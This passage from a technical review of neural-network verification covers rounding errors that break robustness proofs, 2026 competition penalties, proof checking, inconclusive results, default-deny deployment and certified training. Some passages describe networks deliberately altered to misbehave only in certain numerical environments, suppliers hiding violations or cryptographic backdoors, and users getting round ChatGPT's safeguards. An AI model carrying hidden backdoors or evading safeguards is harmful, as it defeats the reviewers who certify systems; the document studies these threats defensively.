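Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether such small errors can invalidate robustness proofs. They took 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images that the complete verifier MIPVerify had proved robust. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched within the allowed radius for an input that the running network misclassified. They repeated the search for five implementations of convolution and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases.

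| Implementation of convolution | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. Jia and Rinard looked for images with almost no margin, so their 26% success rate is not an estimate of how often an ordinary proof fails.

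Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 guarantees nothing, since whoever supplies the network can scale its scores to make rounding errors as large as they like. Loose bounds offer some protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones, so the looseness that often causes an "unknown" also kept it from reporting proofs with almost no margin. It still reported a false proof on a network that Jia and Rinard had built to cause one.

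### Proofs that depend on the machine

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. Careful verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that their intervals contain the exact result. Szász and colleagues proved that these intervals can still fail to contain the deployed network's result if the verifier adds the numbers in a different order than the network does. On parallel hardware, the network's order may change between runs.

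They demonstrated this with altered copies of an MNIST classifier. Each behaves normally in some environments but gives wrong labels in others, depending on the number format or the order of addition. With the same library on the same graphics card, one copy correctly classified 0.11% of test images when given them one at a time and 98.11% when given batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks. Every configuration detected the easiest order-dependent change, but none detected the hardest one or the change that depended on precision. None of the eight environments they tried triggered the hardest change. They argue that a verifier should still detect it, because it is very hard to list every order in which a complex system might add numbers.

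Wrong behaviour planted in a network on purpose is a greater danger to a reviewer approving someone else's network than to a developer verifying their own. But small differences between machines also occur by accident. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs in the 2025 competition broke the requirement on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers therefore published results with and without a numerical tolerance. The tolerance changed only the order of fifth and sixth place.

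### What the 2026 penalties include

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that satisfied a query's constraints only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a proof and a counterexample could then both be correct for the same query. In 2026, the counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with fixed software. If the output broke the requirement exactly, the counterexample invalidated any proof for that query. If the output broke the requirement only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool got its points, but the counterexample did not count against other tools' proofs. Results very close to the boundary still depend on the organisers' choice of software.

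Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the regular track:

| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, the rest on many others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 on others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks built from logical formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
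| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | Networks built from logical formulas |
| αβ-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

A tool gets a penalty if it reports a proof that another tool refutes or reports a violation without a valid counterexample. The published totals combine the two kinds of error. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples, so many of its 955 penalties are probably not for false proofs. For NeuralSAT, nnenum and αβ-CROWN, the totals do not show which kind of error occurred.

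SobolBox's two penalties were probably for false proofs, because it infers "unsat" from samples. Of the 21 image-generator queries, αβ-CROWN proved eight, found violations in 12 and left one open. SobolBox got credit for nine proofs and ten violations, so its penalties must be for the other two violated properties. Its ninth credited proof is for the query that αβ-CROWN left open, where the organisers had no counterexample to refute it.

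The penalties therefore undercount false proofs, because a false proof is penalised only if some tool finds an exact counterexample. The organisers could check proofs directly on some benchmarks where the right answers are known in advance. One such benchmark encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas as networks. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using such known answers in future scoring.

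### When an answer is worth the risk

Under the competition's scoring (10 points for a correct answer, −150 for a wrong one, none for "unknown"), an answer that is correct with probability p has an expected score of

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150

This is positive only if p is above 150/160, or 93.75%. SobolBox gave a definite answer to all 21 image-generator queries and got credit for 19, or 90.5%. It scored 190 − 300 = −110 points, so it would have done better to return "unknown" every time.

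The calculation assumes that the organisers catch every wrong answer. If they catch only half, a tool gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 87.5%. The competition also counts a negative benchmark total as zero, so after enough mistakes on one benchmark, further mistakes there don't lower the tool's score. Even so, the penalties affected the ranking. Without them, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 points instead of 1,726 and finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

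The same reasoning applies to a safety gate. Let B be the benefit of approving a network that meets the requirement, and H the harm of approving one that doesn't. If refusing approval has a value of zero, approval is worthwhile only if the probability that the proof is right exceeds H/(B + H). This threshold is 93.75%, as in the competition, if H is 15 times B, and 99.9% if H is 1,000 times B.

An approval usually depends on many proofs. To be 99% sure that 186 proofs are all correct, a developer needs an error rate below about one in 18,500 per proof, if errors are independent. Errors often aren't independent, because one bug can invalidate every proof that involves a particular type of layer.

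The competition penalises false proofs and invalid counterexamples equally, but a safety gate should treat them differently. A reviewer can check a counterexample in seconds by running the network on it, and an invalid one at worst delays a good network. A false proof may let a dangerous network into use, and the error may go unnoticed until after deployment. The gate should therefore record the tool version, settings and hardware behind each proof. When someone finds a bug like the one in auto_LiRPA, reviewers can suspend the approvals that depended on the faulty code and rerun the affected queries.

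### Proofs that a small program can check

Nobody has to trust a large verifier if it writes out its search tree, because a much simpler program can then check the contradiction at the end of each branch. Take the claim that f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1.5 on [−1, 1], and the branch where x is positive. With y₁ and y₂ for the outputs of the two neurons, the network's equations are

f − y₁ − y₂ = 0

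y₁ − x = 0

Adding the two equations gives f − x − y₂ = 0. A violation would need f > 1.5, but x is at most 1 and y₂ is 0, so the left side would be more than 0.5, which is a contradiction. The proof for this case consists of the weights 1 and 1, by which the checker multiplies the equations before adding them. The verifier has to find these weights, while the checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

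*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* added proofs of this kind to Marabou. If numerical errors have led to a wrong "unsat", the check fails and the user gets a warning. The first checker was a C++ program that also rounded its results. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in a language whose theorem prover can reason about the program. Their version uses exact arithmetic, and they formally proved that whenever it accepts a proof, no counterexample exists. On two benchmarks, it took on average about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking together.

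Producing proofs also slows the verifier. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), large proofs use a lot of memory, and verifiers have to switch off optimisations that the proof format does not support. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary proof steps, which makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%, but adds 7% to 20% to verification time.

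Few verifiers can produce proofs. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Picid* that those that do use their own formats. Duong and colleagues propose a common format based on the case splits that many verifiers share, along with a checking algorithm that they proved correct. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition.

A checked proof rules out errors in the verifier's search, but it still applies to the network as computed in real-number arithmetic. Szász and colleagues stress that exact arithmetic in the verifier does not solve the problem they describe unless the deployed network also computes exactly.

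### Agreement between tools

Running a second verifier is easier than producing proofs, but two tools may share the same bug. αβ-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all use auto_LiRPA, so agreement among the three that a property holds is weaker evidence than it seems. Tools with separate code can also share an assumption about arithmetic. The eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested shared one.

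Requiring proofs from two verifiers also leads to more inconclusive results. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, αβ-CROWN proved 127 properties and PyRAT proved 88, so a rule requiring both proofs could accept at most 88. If the second verifier returns "unknown", it has neither confirmed nor refuted the first one's proof.

ACT uses an internal check that takes less computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the results lie within the bounds ACT has computed. A result outside the bounds reveals an error, but a bug can go unnoticed if no sample exposes it.

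### Verifying the arithmetic or the code that will run

A verifier can account for rounding if it widens its bounds by the largest rounding error the deployed network could make. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point error when it runs on a CPU, but they don't claim this for GPUs. Jia and Rinard recommend that the developers of every such verifier state which implementations the verifier's proofs cover, because a faster convolution algorithm or a shorter number format can invalidate those proofs.

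The task is easier if the deployed network always performs its operations in the same known order. A verifier that follows this order, with the same precision and rounding rules, can give bounds that hold for the running network. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the one that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that this problem is NP-hard, and they prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find it.

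Another option is to change the network so that all weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large compared with the possible rounding error, the program can round each result back to its exact value, and the verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function. Jia and Rinard note that researchers know much less about how to train such networks to be robust, and how to verify them, than they do for ordinary networks. The binarised traffic-sign networks, for which no tool proved anything, are an extreme case of this approach.

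A developer can also write the network as a C program and give it to a general software verifier, which analyzes the actual number formats and operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 tasks, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the tasks and incorrect ones on 3%, so roughly one in five of their definite answers was wrong. Supplying code for mathematical functions the tools did not fully support, such as the hyperbolic tangent, hardly helped. Most of the tools improved a lot between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out, but still cannot reliably check more than one layer at a time.

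## What an inconclusive result says about the network

When a verifier returns "unknown", it has usually tried and failed both to find a counterexample and to complete a proof. The failed search makes a violation less likely, but the failed proof makes one more likely. Which effect is larger depends on how good the tool is at each task.

### How likely a violation is

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 similar queries, and the property being checked is violated in 250 and holds in 750. The tool's falsifier finds 80% of the violations, and its prover proves 40% of the properties that hold.

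- Of the 250 violated queries, the falsifier settles 200 and misses 50.
- Of the 750 true properties, the prover settles 300 and fails on 450.

That leaves 500 inconclusive results, of which 50, or 10%, are violations. Before the run, a given query had a 25% chance of being a violation, so an "unknown" result here makes a violation less likely.

In general, let p be the share of queries that are violated, d the share of violations that the falsifier finds, and c the share of true properties that the tool proves. If the tool's definite answers are correct, then

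P(violated given inconclusive) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

The numerator is the share of all queries that are violated but for which the tool finds no counterexample. The denominator adds the share that hold but for which it finds no proof. An inconclusive result multiplies the odds of a violation by (1 − d)/(1 − c), so it makes a violation more likely whenever the tool's success rate is higher on queries that hold than on queries that are violated.

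A better prover makes each "unknown" more likely to be a violation. If the prover in the example handled 90% of the true properties instead of 40%, it would fail on only 75 of them. The falsifier would still miss 50 violations, so 50 of the 125 inconclusive results, or 40%, would be violations. A better falsifier would lower that share.

If the tool cannot process the queries, d and c are both zero and the probability stays at p. This is common with some tools. In tests of software verifiers by Manino and colleagues, more than half of the inconclusive verdicts were timeouts at around 900 seconds, but almost a third came within the first few seconds because many tools rejected the query.

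### What stronger tools found

The 2026 competition provides a test of the formula because stronger tools settled many of the queries that the baseline, SuperSimple, left open. SuperSimple's attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input step by step in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. The table combines SuperSimple's results with the answers Ladner and colleagues list for each query.

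| Benchmark | Violated | Violations found | True properties proved | Left open | Violated among those left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 47 of 186 | 38 of 47 | 54 of 139 | 94 | 9 |
| safeNLP | 662 of 1,080 | 662 of 662 | 161 of 418 | 257 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench | 45 of 59 with a known answer | 0 of 45 | 11 of 14 | 49 | 45, with one unresolved |

For ACAS Xu, "unknown" lowered the probability of a violation from 25% to just under 10%. For safeNLP, it lowered the probability from 61% to zero, since the attack had already found every violation. For SoundnessBench, it raised the probability from about 75% to at least 92%, because the designers had hidden the counterexamples from this kind of attack. αβ-CROWN got its only penalty on the unresolved query. No other tool answered that query, so none supplied a counterexample that could have refuted a proof, and the penalty was probably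 for an invalid counterexample.

SoundnessBench is the exception among these benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, including ACAS Xu and safeNLP, SuperSimple gave some answers without a penalty and αβ-CROWN settled every query. SuperSimple left 650 queries open on these eight, and only the nine from ACAS Xu are violated. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple left 167 queries open. αβ-CROWN proved 127 of them and left the other 40 open, so anywhere from zero to 24% of the 167 could be violated.

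αβ-CROWN found a counterexample for each of the nine ACAS Xu violations in about half a second or less. Reluplex timed out on five ACAS Xu queries in 2017, four for property 1 and one for property 7. If the competition's list follows the order of the properties, as the pattern of answers suggests, property 1 holds on all 45 networks and property 7 is violated. In that case, four of the five timeouts were on properties that hold, and the fifth was on a violated property, for which αβ-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

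### The same output from different tools

Even on a single benchmark, "unknown" can mean opposite things depending on the tool. These are the ACAS Xu results of six tools that left some queries open:

| Tool | Proved, of 139 | Violations found, of 47 | Left open | Violated among those left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 94 | 9 (10%) |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 68 | 9 (13%) |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 7 | 1 (14%) |
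| NNV | 130 | 47 | 9 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 3 | 3 (100%) |

NeuralSAT proved every true property, so any query it left open is violated. CORA found every violation, so the two queries it left open both hold. On SoundnessBench, however, CORA proved all 14 true properties and found no violations, so every query it left open is violated, except perhaps the unresolved one.

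None of these percentages applies directly to deployed systems, because the benchmarks are not random samples of them. The benchmarks' designers largely determined p by filtering the queries and, for the two-level lattice networks, by choosing thresholds that favour violations. Some benchmarks fix p completely. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every query in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench was violated, so any "unknown" there was a missed violation. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), every property holds by construction, and verifiers still time out on some.

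### Estimating the probability for a new network

A developer with a new network doesn't know p, d or c, because all three depend on the true answers to the open queries. The detection rate d is especially easy to overestimate. An attack looks good when measured against known violations, partly because those are the ones that attacks can find.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) partly avoided this problem by comparing PGD with a complete verifier. The verifier found counterexamples for every image on which PGD succeeded and for some that PGD missed. PGD was far more likely to miss when the smallest change that fooled the network was close to the allowed radius. Counterexamples then lie only in a thin region near the edge of the input set, which an attack can easily miss.

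The strongest tools miss violations too. On one query from the certified-training benchmark, Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds, while no other tool, including αβ-CROWN, gave an answer. αβ-CROWN also left at least one violated TinyImageNet query unresolved, since it found 38 violations there and Vibecheck found 39.

A developer can estimate the share of violations among the open queries by picking some at random and putting much more effort into each than would be practical for all of them. If 46 out of 50 hold and four stay open, at most 8% of the sample is violated. Picking the queries that look easiest would bias the estimate.

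This estimate can fail if someone has hidden a violation. SuperSimple's attack found 81% of the violations on ACAS Xu and none on SoundnessBench, so a detection rate d measured on ordinary networks can't be applied to a network from an untrusted supplier. A reviewer should assume that d is close to zero for any attack the supplier could have tried beforehand. With p at 10% and c at 90%, lowering d from 80% to zero raises the probability that an open query is violated from 18% to 53%.

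### Stronger attacks

After an inconclusive result, the next step that takes the least compute is usually a stronger attack. If it succeeds, it proves that the network violates the property, but if it fails, a violation is less likely but still possible.

A second attack helps most when it works differently from the first. In the example with 1,000 queries, an attack that found half of the 50 missed violations would leave 25 among 475 open queries, or about 5%. Repeating the first attack with the same settings might find none of the 50. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) repeats an attack with randomly chosen step sizes and momentum, and also tests the inputs at which the verifier's lower bound is worst. If these searches and a separate PGD attack find no violation, the paper calls the network "empirically robust" on that image, which is a fair description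 because robustness has not been proven.

A verifier can look for counterexamples while it searches for a proof. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) presents Oliva, which first explores the branches it estimates are most likely to contain a counterexample. If those estimates are poor, Oliva can spend all its time in the wrong branches, so a second version sometimes tries branches rated less likely. Oliva still proves the property if it rules out a counterexample in every branch. If it times out, the developer at least knows that it tried the branches it rated most likely to contain one.

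### More time or another tool

With more time, a verifier may find a proof or a counterexample, but proofs often take much longer. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, ran 2,011 queries about blurred images. The verifier found 212 violations in an average of 43.5 seconds each and completed 548 proofs in an average of 8,014 seconds each, more than two hours. The other 1,251 queries timed out.

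Given this difference, a query that has run for an hour without a counterexample looks more likely to hold than it did at the start. But the averages include only queries that finished, so if some counterexamples take hours to find, their queries are among the timeouts and don't count toward the 43.5-second average. The gap also depends on the property. On another set of 2,011 queries about the same detector, the verifier settled every query within five minutes, and proofs took only about 25 seconds longer than counterexamples.

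Switching to another method can settle more queries than waiting longer. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* reports an earlier comparison on ACAS Xu in which Reluplex settled 79.26% of the queries within two hours each, while the best new method settled 98.40% within one hour each. Even an incomplete method can help. The 2017 study of mixed-integer programming mentions 372 images on which its complete verifier ran out of time but another method found a proof.

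Trying several verifiers until one succeeds does not weaken the proof if they are all sound. Repeating a statistical test until it gives the desired result is different, because each repetition adds a chance of success by luck. Real verifiers have bugs, however, and each additional tool adds some risk of a false proof, so a proof from the last of six tools deserves a closer check than one from the first.

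### Locating the unsettled part

A developer can also split the input set and record the result for each piece. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes how the tool VERAPAK does this. VERAPAK keeps a queue of boxes whose status is unknown and searches them one at a time for a counterexample. When it finds one, it divides the box to isolate the counterexample in a small piece. The verifier tries to prove the pieces that seem safe. The process ends when every piece is known to be safe or unsafe, or when time runs out. If time runs out, the boxes left in the queue contain the unsettled inputs.

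An inconclusive result can be very informative when the inputs have a physical meaning. Suppose a verifier splits the input set of an ACAS Xu property into 32 equal boxes and proves the property for 31 of them. The limits of the last box are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can judge whether aircraft ever meet under those conditions. The 31 proofs hold for their own boxes regardless of the result for the last one, so they are useful if the system can restrict the network to proved inputs.

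The size of the unsettled part does not measure the probability of a failure. The share of aircraft encounters that fall in that box may be much larger or smaller than 1/32, and the box may contain no violation. For images, volume is practically meaningless. Shortening every side of a 3,072-dimensional box by 1% reduces its volume by a factor of more than ten trillion. A proof that covers nearly all of the volume could therefore leave out most of the images that matter.

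*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that makes the splitting faster by replacing certainty with a probabilistic guarantee that the resulting regions are safe. The method samples points and chooses cuts that separate safe points from violations, then stops when no unknown regions remain or when those left are small enough. A developer who needs a proof has to submit the resulting safe regions to a sound verifier.

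### The largest provable perturbation

When a robustness query is inconclusive, the developer can look for the largest radius at which a proof succeeds and the smallest at which a counterexample exists. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) automates this search:

1. Start with a lower and an upper bound on the network's true limit ε*, the radius at which robustness ends.
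2. Run the verifier at a radius between them.
3. If it proves robustness, raise the lower bound to that radius. If it finds a counterexample, reduce the upper bound.
4. Repeat until the bounds are close enough or the time runs out.

A timeout at one radius changes neither bound, so the search must try another radius. The verifier can save work by reusing conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states it has already ruled out.

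Suppose the specification requires a radius of 2/255, and the search finds a proof at 1/255 and a counterexample at 4/255. The original query is still open, but the developer has a guarantee for changes of up to 1/255. A counterexample at 2.1/255 would be a stronger reason to suspect a violation at 2/255, since PGD tends to miss counterexamples near the edge.

When the specification limits how many pixels may change, the two bounds can meet exactly. *FocusBranch* (2026) shows images for which it proved robustness against changes to a given number of pixels, but changing one more pixel fooled the network. The limit for these images is therefore known. A developer who needs robustness at the higher number has to change the network, because more verification cannot help.

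### When to stop

A counterexample or a proof of the full property ends a branch-and-bound search. If the number of open cases keeps growing before then and the worst bound hardly improves, switching to a different tool is a better use of the remaining time.

The developer should also stop when no likely answer would change the decision. If a network already has confirmed violations that rule it out, its other queries can wait. If it has none and the queries concern a dangerous failure, even a 1% chance that an open query is violated may justify several more days of computing. Setting the budget, the tools and the order of the steps before the first run helps keep a developer who wants to release the network from ending the search for counterexamples too early.

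Published totals should include unresolved queries. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports robustness only for the cases that its verifier settled, and leaves out timeouts. Timeouts made up 1% to 5% of the cases in its main results, so including them could change the reported shares by at most five percentage points. Leaving out timeouts would be seriously misleading in the wildfire study, where the blur property held for 72% of the settled queries but could hold for anywhere from 27% to 89% of all queries, including timeouts.

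## Refusing deployment without a proof

Under default deny, nobody may use a network until a verifier has proved every required property. An inconclusive result blocks deployment just as a counterexample does. The rule gives the strongest protection of the three options, but it can keep good systems out of use. How often this happens depends largely on whether one "unknown" blocks the whole network or only its use on a small part of the input set.

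### The procedure

The rule only works if people settle the details before the first run:

1. People who understand the hazard write the list of required properties. For a collision-avoidance system, these would be aviation engineers and the regulator, not the team that trained the network.
2. A reviewer fixes the verifier, its version and settings, the hardware, the time limit and the retries allowed.
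3. The reviewer runs every query on the exact network file that the developer wants to deploy.
4. If the verifier proves every property, the reviewer approves that file, together with the software and hardware that will run it.
5. If a query is violated, the developer has to change the network. If a query is inconclusive, the developer may use the allowed retries, and after that has to change the network or give up on deploying it.
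6. Any change to a property goes back to the people who wrote the list.

The verification competition also fixes its time limits and checking software in advance, but it assigns the burden of proof differently from default deny. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues require the one that reports a violation to produce a valid counterexample, and otherwise they accept the other tool's proof. Under default deny, the developer has to show that the property holds, and a reviewer who suspects a violation doesn't have to find one.

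### The arithmetic of demanding every proof

Suppose that all the required properties hold and that each query has a 5% chance of no answer, which is close to the timeout rate for the certified CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks. With 100 independent queries, the chance that the verifier settles all of them is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. For a 90% chance, the verifier could fail on no more than about one query in 950.

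If a verifier has a 95% chance of proving each of 100 queries, and the results are independent, it has about a 0.6% chance of proving all 100. Queries on one network are rarely independent, because they involve the same layers and many of the same unstable neurons. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance of proving all 100 would be 95%. Real networks probably fall somewhere in between, so a developer has to measure how often the verifier proves the whole list, as well as its average success rate per query.

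A more careful specification, with more queries, is also less likely to be settled in full. With ten independent queries instead of 100, the chance of settling all of them is 60%, so a developer who can influence the list has a reason to keep it short.

A deployment rule for an image classifier can't sensibly require a proof for every test image, because the network misclassifies some of them. The rule needs a minimum certified accuracy instead. If the minimum were 70% at radius 2/255, both of the certified CIFAR-10 networks would fail, but both would pass if the verifier could prove every property that timed out.

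Default deny can reject a network for a real violation as well as for an inconclusive result. In the 2026 competition, 47 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries are violated, so default deny would have rejected the networks concerned even with a perfect verifier.

### Why the developer should carry the burden

Default deny does not depend on anyone's skill at finding counterexamples. On SoundnessBench, which contains hidden counterexamples, it would have blocked every query that SuperSimple left open, and nearly all of those were violated. A violation can get past default deny only if the verifier reports a false proof. This protection matters most when the reviewer doesn't trust the supplier.

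In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about AI systems in general. They point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. A supplier can also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe, which tests alone cannot do.

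Proponents of requiring a proof compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for quantitative safety assessment, but a mathematical proof is only one form of such assessment.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They write that anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons should "never run versions that don't provably obey" those requirements. They would enforce this rule in hardware, with powerful chips that would run only programs that came with a proof of compliance.

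Tegmark and Omohundro model their policy on US drug approval. Drug companies invest heavily in clinical trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. The two expect a proof requirement to have the same effect on AI developers. The incentive argument is plausible, but clinical trials produce statistical evidence, so the analogy supports making developers show that their systems are safe but doesn't justify demanding a mathematical proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark makes a somewhat weaker demand, that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

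Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, also accept less than a full proof, so a system could qualify as guaranteed safe under their scheme and still fail a strict default-deny rule. Their scheme has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier may prove that the specification always holds or give a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. Without a proof, they also allow an estimate of that limit that converges as computing time increases. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. For strong guarantees they require at least level 8, where the developer knows how much of the input space is still uncovered when the analysis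 stops.

### Running the network only where a proof exists

A milder version of the rule applies default deny to each region of the input set separately. The network runs only in regions where the verifier has proved the required property, and a trusted table or controller covers the rest. An "unknown" result may then slightly increase memory use or reduce performance, but it doesn't block the whole deployment.

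Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed such a hybrid for ACAS Xu. They treat the original lookup table as the specification, which is a much stronger requirement than the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the input space into boxes whose boundaries are neighbouring values in the table.
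2. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives there.
3. Ask a verifier whether every advisory the network can give anywhere in the box is on the list.
4. If the answer is a proof, leave the box to the network. Otherwise, store the table's entries for that box in a "safety net".
5. In flight, check first whether the current input lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table's advisory, and if not, run the network.

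Suppose the table gives "weak left" at some corners of a box and "strong left" at the others. The network is then allowed to give either advisory inside the box. If the verifier can't rule out that the network gives "clear of conflict" there, the box goes into the safety net, even if the network would never give that advisory.

To keep the problem manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and assumed that the aircraft had already lost vertical separation. That left three inputs and 304,000 boxes to check. They first ran DeepPoly, a fast bounding method, which took about 15 minutes per design. They then ran two complete solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided. This took 48 hours for one of their two chosen designs and 56 hours for the other. The hard boxes were mostly those in which ACAS Xu orders a turn.

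Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, summarise the results for the two designs:

| Hidden layers | Agreement with the table | Networks | Safety net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 neurons each | 95.4% | 122 MB | 162 kB |
| Decreasing width | 95.8% | 218 MB | 39 kB |

The share of boxes with a proof can exceed the agreement rate, because a box passes if the network gives any of the advisories listed for it. Storing the corners of one box takes 24 bytes, so safety nets of these sizes can hold at most about 6,750 and 1,625 boxes, which suggests that the verifiers proved roughly 98% and 99.5% of the boxes. The network sizes are puzzling and may not be a good guide to what a hybrid needs, since the 45 networks that Katz and colleagues verified fit into less than three megabytes.

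Christensen and colleagues built new safety nets for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems. They ran each network on every point of the table's grid instead of using a verifier, and stored the points that the network got wrong. The grid has 53,792 points for each horizontal network and 4,053,465 for each vertical one. In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% of the points right. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal avoidance and more than ten times smaller for vertical avoidance.

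This method cannot return "unknown", because running the network on a point always gives an answer. But it guarantees the advisory only at grid points, whereas Damour and colleagues' boxes also cover the inputs in between. Real distances and angles almost never fall exactly on the grid, so the guarantee would apply in flight only if the system rounded every input to a grid point before running the network.

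### An exact alternative to the network

A network can have a high average agreement rate because most states need no action, and still be unreliable in the states where a wrong advisory could cause a collision. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel et al., 2026) compared five of the original 45 networks with the full tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the correct table entry was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it was a turn.

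Boniol and colleagues propose doing without the network. A binary decision diagram is a graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input, in which identical sub-graphs appear only once. Large regions of the ACAS Xu table share the same advisory, so the diagram is small, and it gives exactly the table's advisory for every state. There is one table for each of the five possible previous advisories, and the memory needed per table is:

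| Representation | Memory per table | Same advisories as the table |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | Yes |
| Networks alone | 0.5 MB | No |
| Networks with a safety net | At least 65 MB | Yes |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | Yes |

The diagram was also faster on average than the networks on every processor tested. Checking a property on the diagram means determining whether any state satisfies the property's input conditions and gives a forbidden advisory, and the answer is always yes or no.

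The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the diagrams store only the chosen advisory, while the table stores a score for every advisory. ACAS Xu needs those scores when it faces several intruders at once, so the diagrams work only for a single intruder. Still, in the single-intruder case, a developer who needs a proof does better without a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly predicted that, for powerful systems, neural networks will help discover algorithms and proofs, but the programs people deploy with proofs will generally not be neural networks.

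### What certified training costs

No lookup table defines the right label for every photograph, so a developer of an image classifier can't build this kind of safety net. The main option is certified training, which makes the network itself easier to verify. For each training image, it works roughly like this:

1. Take the box of allowed changes around the image and compute bounds on every score, usually with interval arithmetic.
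2. Form the worst case that the bounds permit: the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible score for every other class.
3. Compute the training loss, which measures how wrong the answer is, for these worst-case scores.
4. Add it to the ordinary loss with some weight w, and adjust the network to reduce

(1 − w) · ordinary loss + w · worst-case loss

Suppose the score bounds for a picture of a dog are 2 to 5 for "dog" and 1 to 3 for "cat". In the worst case, "cat" scores 3 and "dog" scores 2, so the network incurs a penalty even if it labels the picture correctly under every allowed change. Training can reduce this penalty by making the network more robust or by tightening its bounds, for example by leaving fewer neurons unstable.

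In the MNIST tests by Salman and colleagues, exact search could prove about 66% of images robust after training on adversarial examples and 86% after training with a relaxation.

On CIFAR-10, certified networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. The standard certified network for a radius of 2/255 has an accuracy of 83.54% (66.04% certified), and the one for 8/255 has 57.19% (35.49% certified). The first has more than three times the error rate of an ordinary network, and the second more than eight times.

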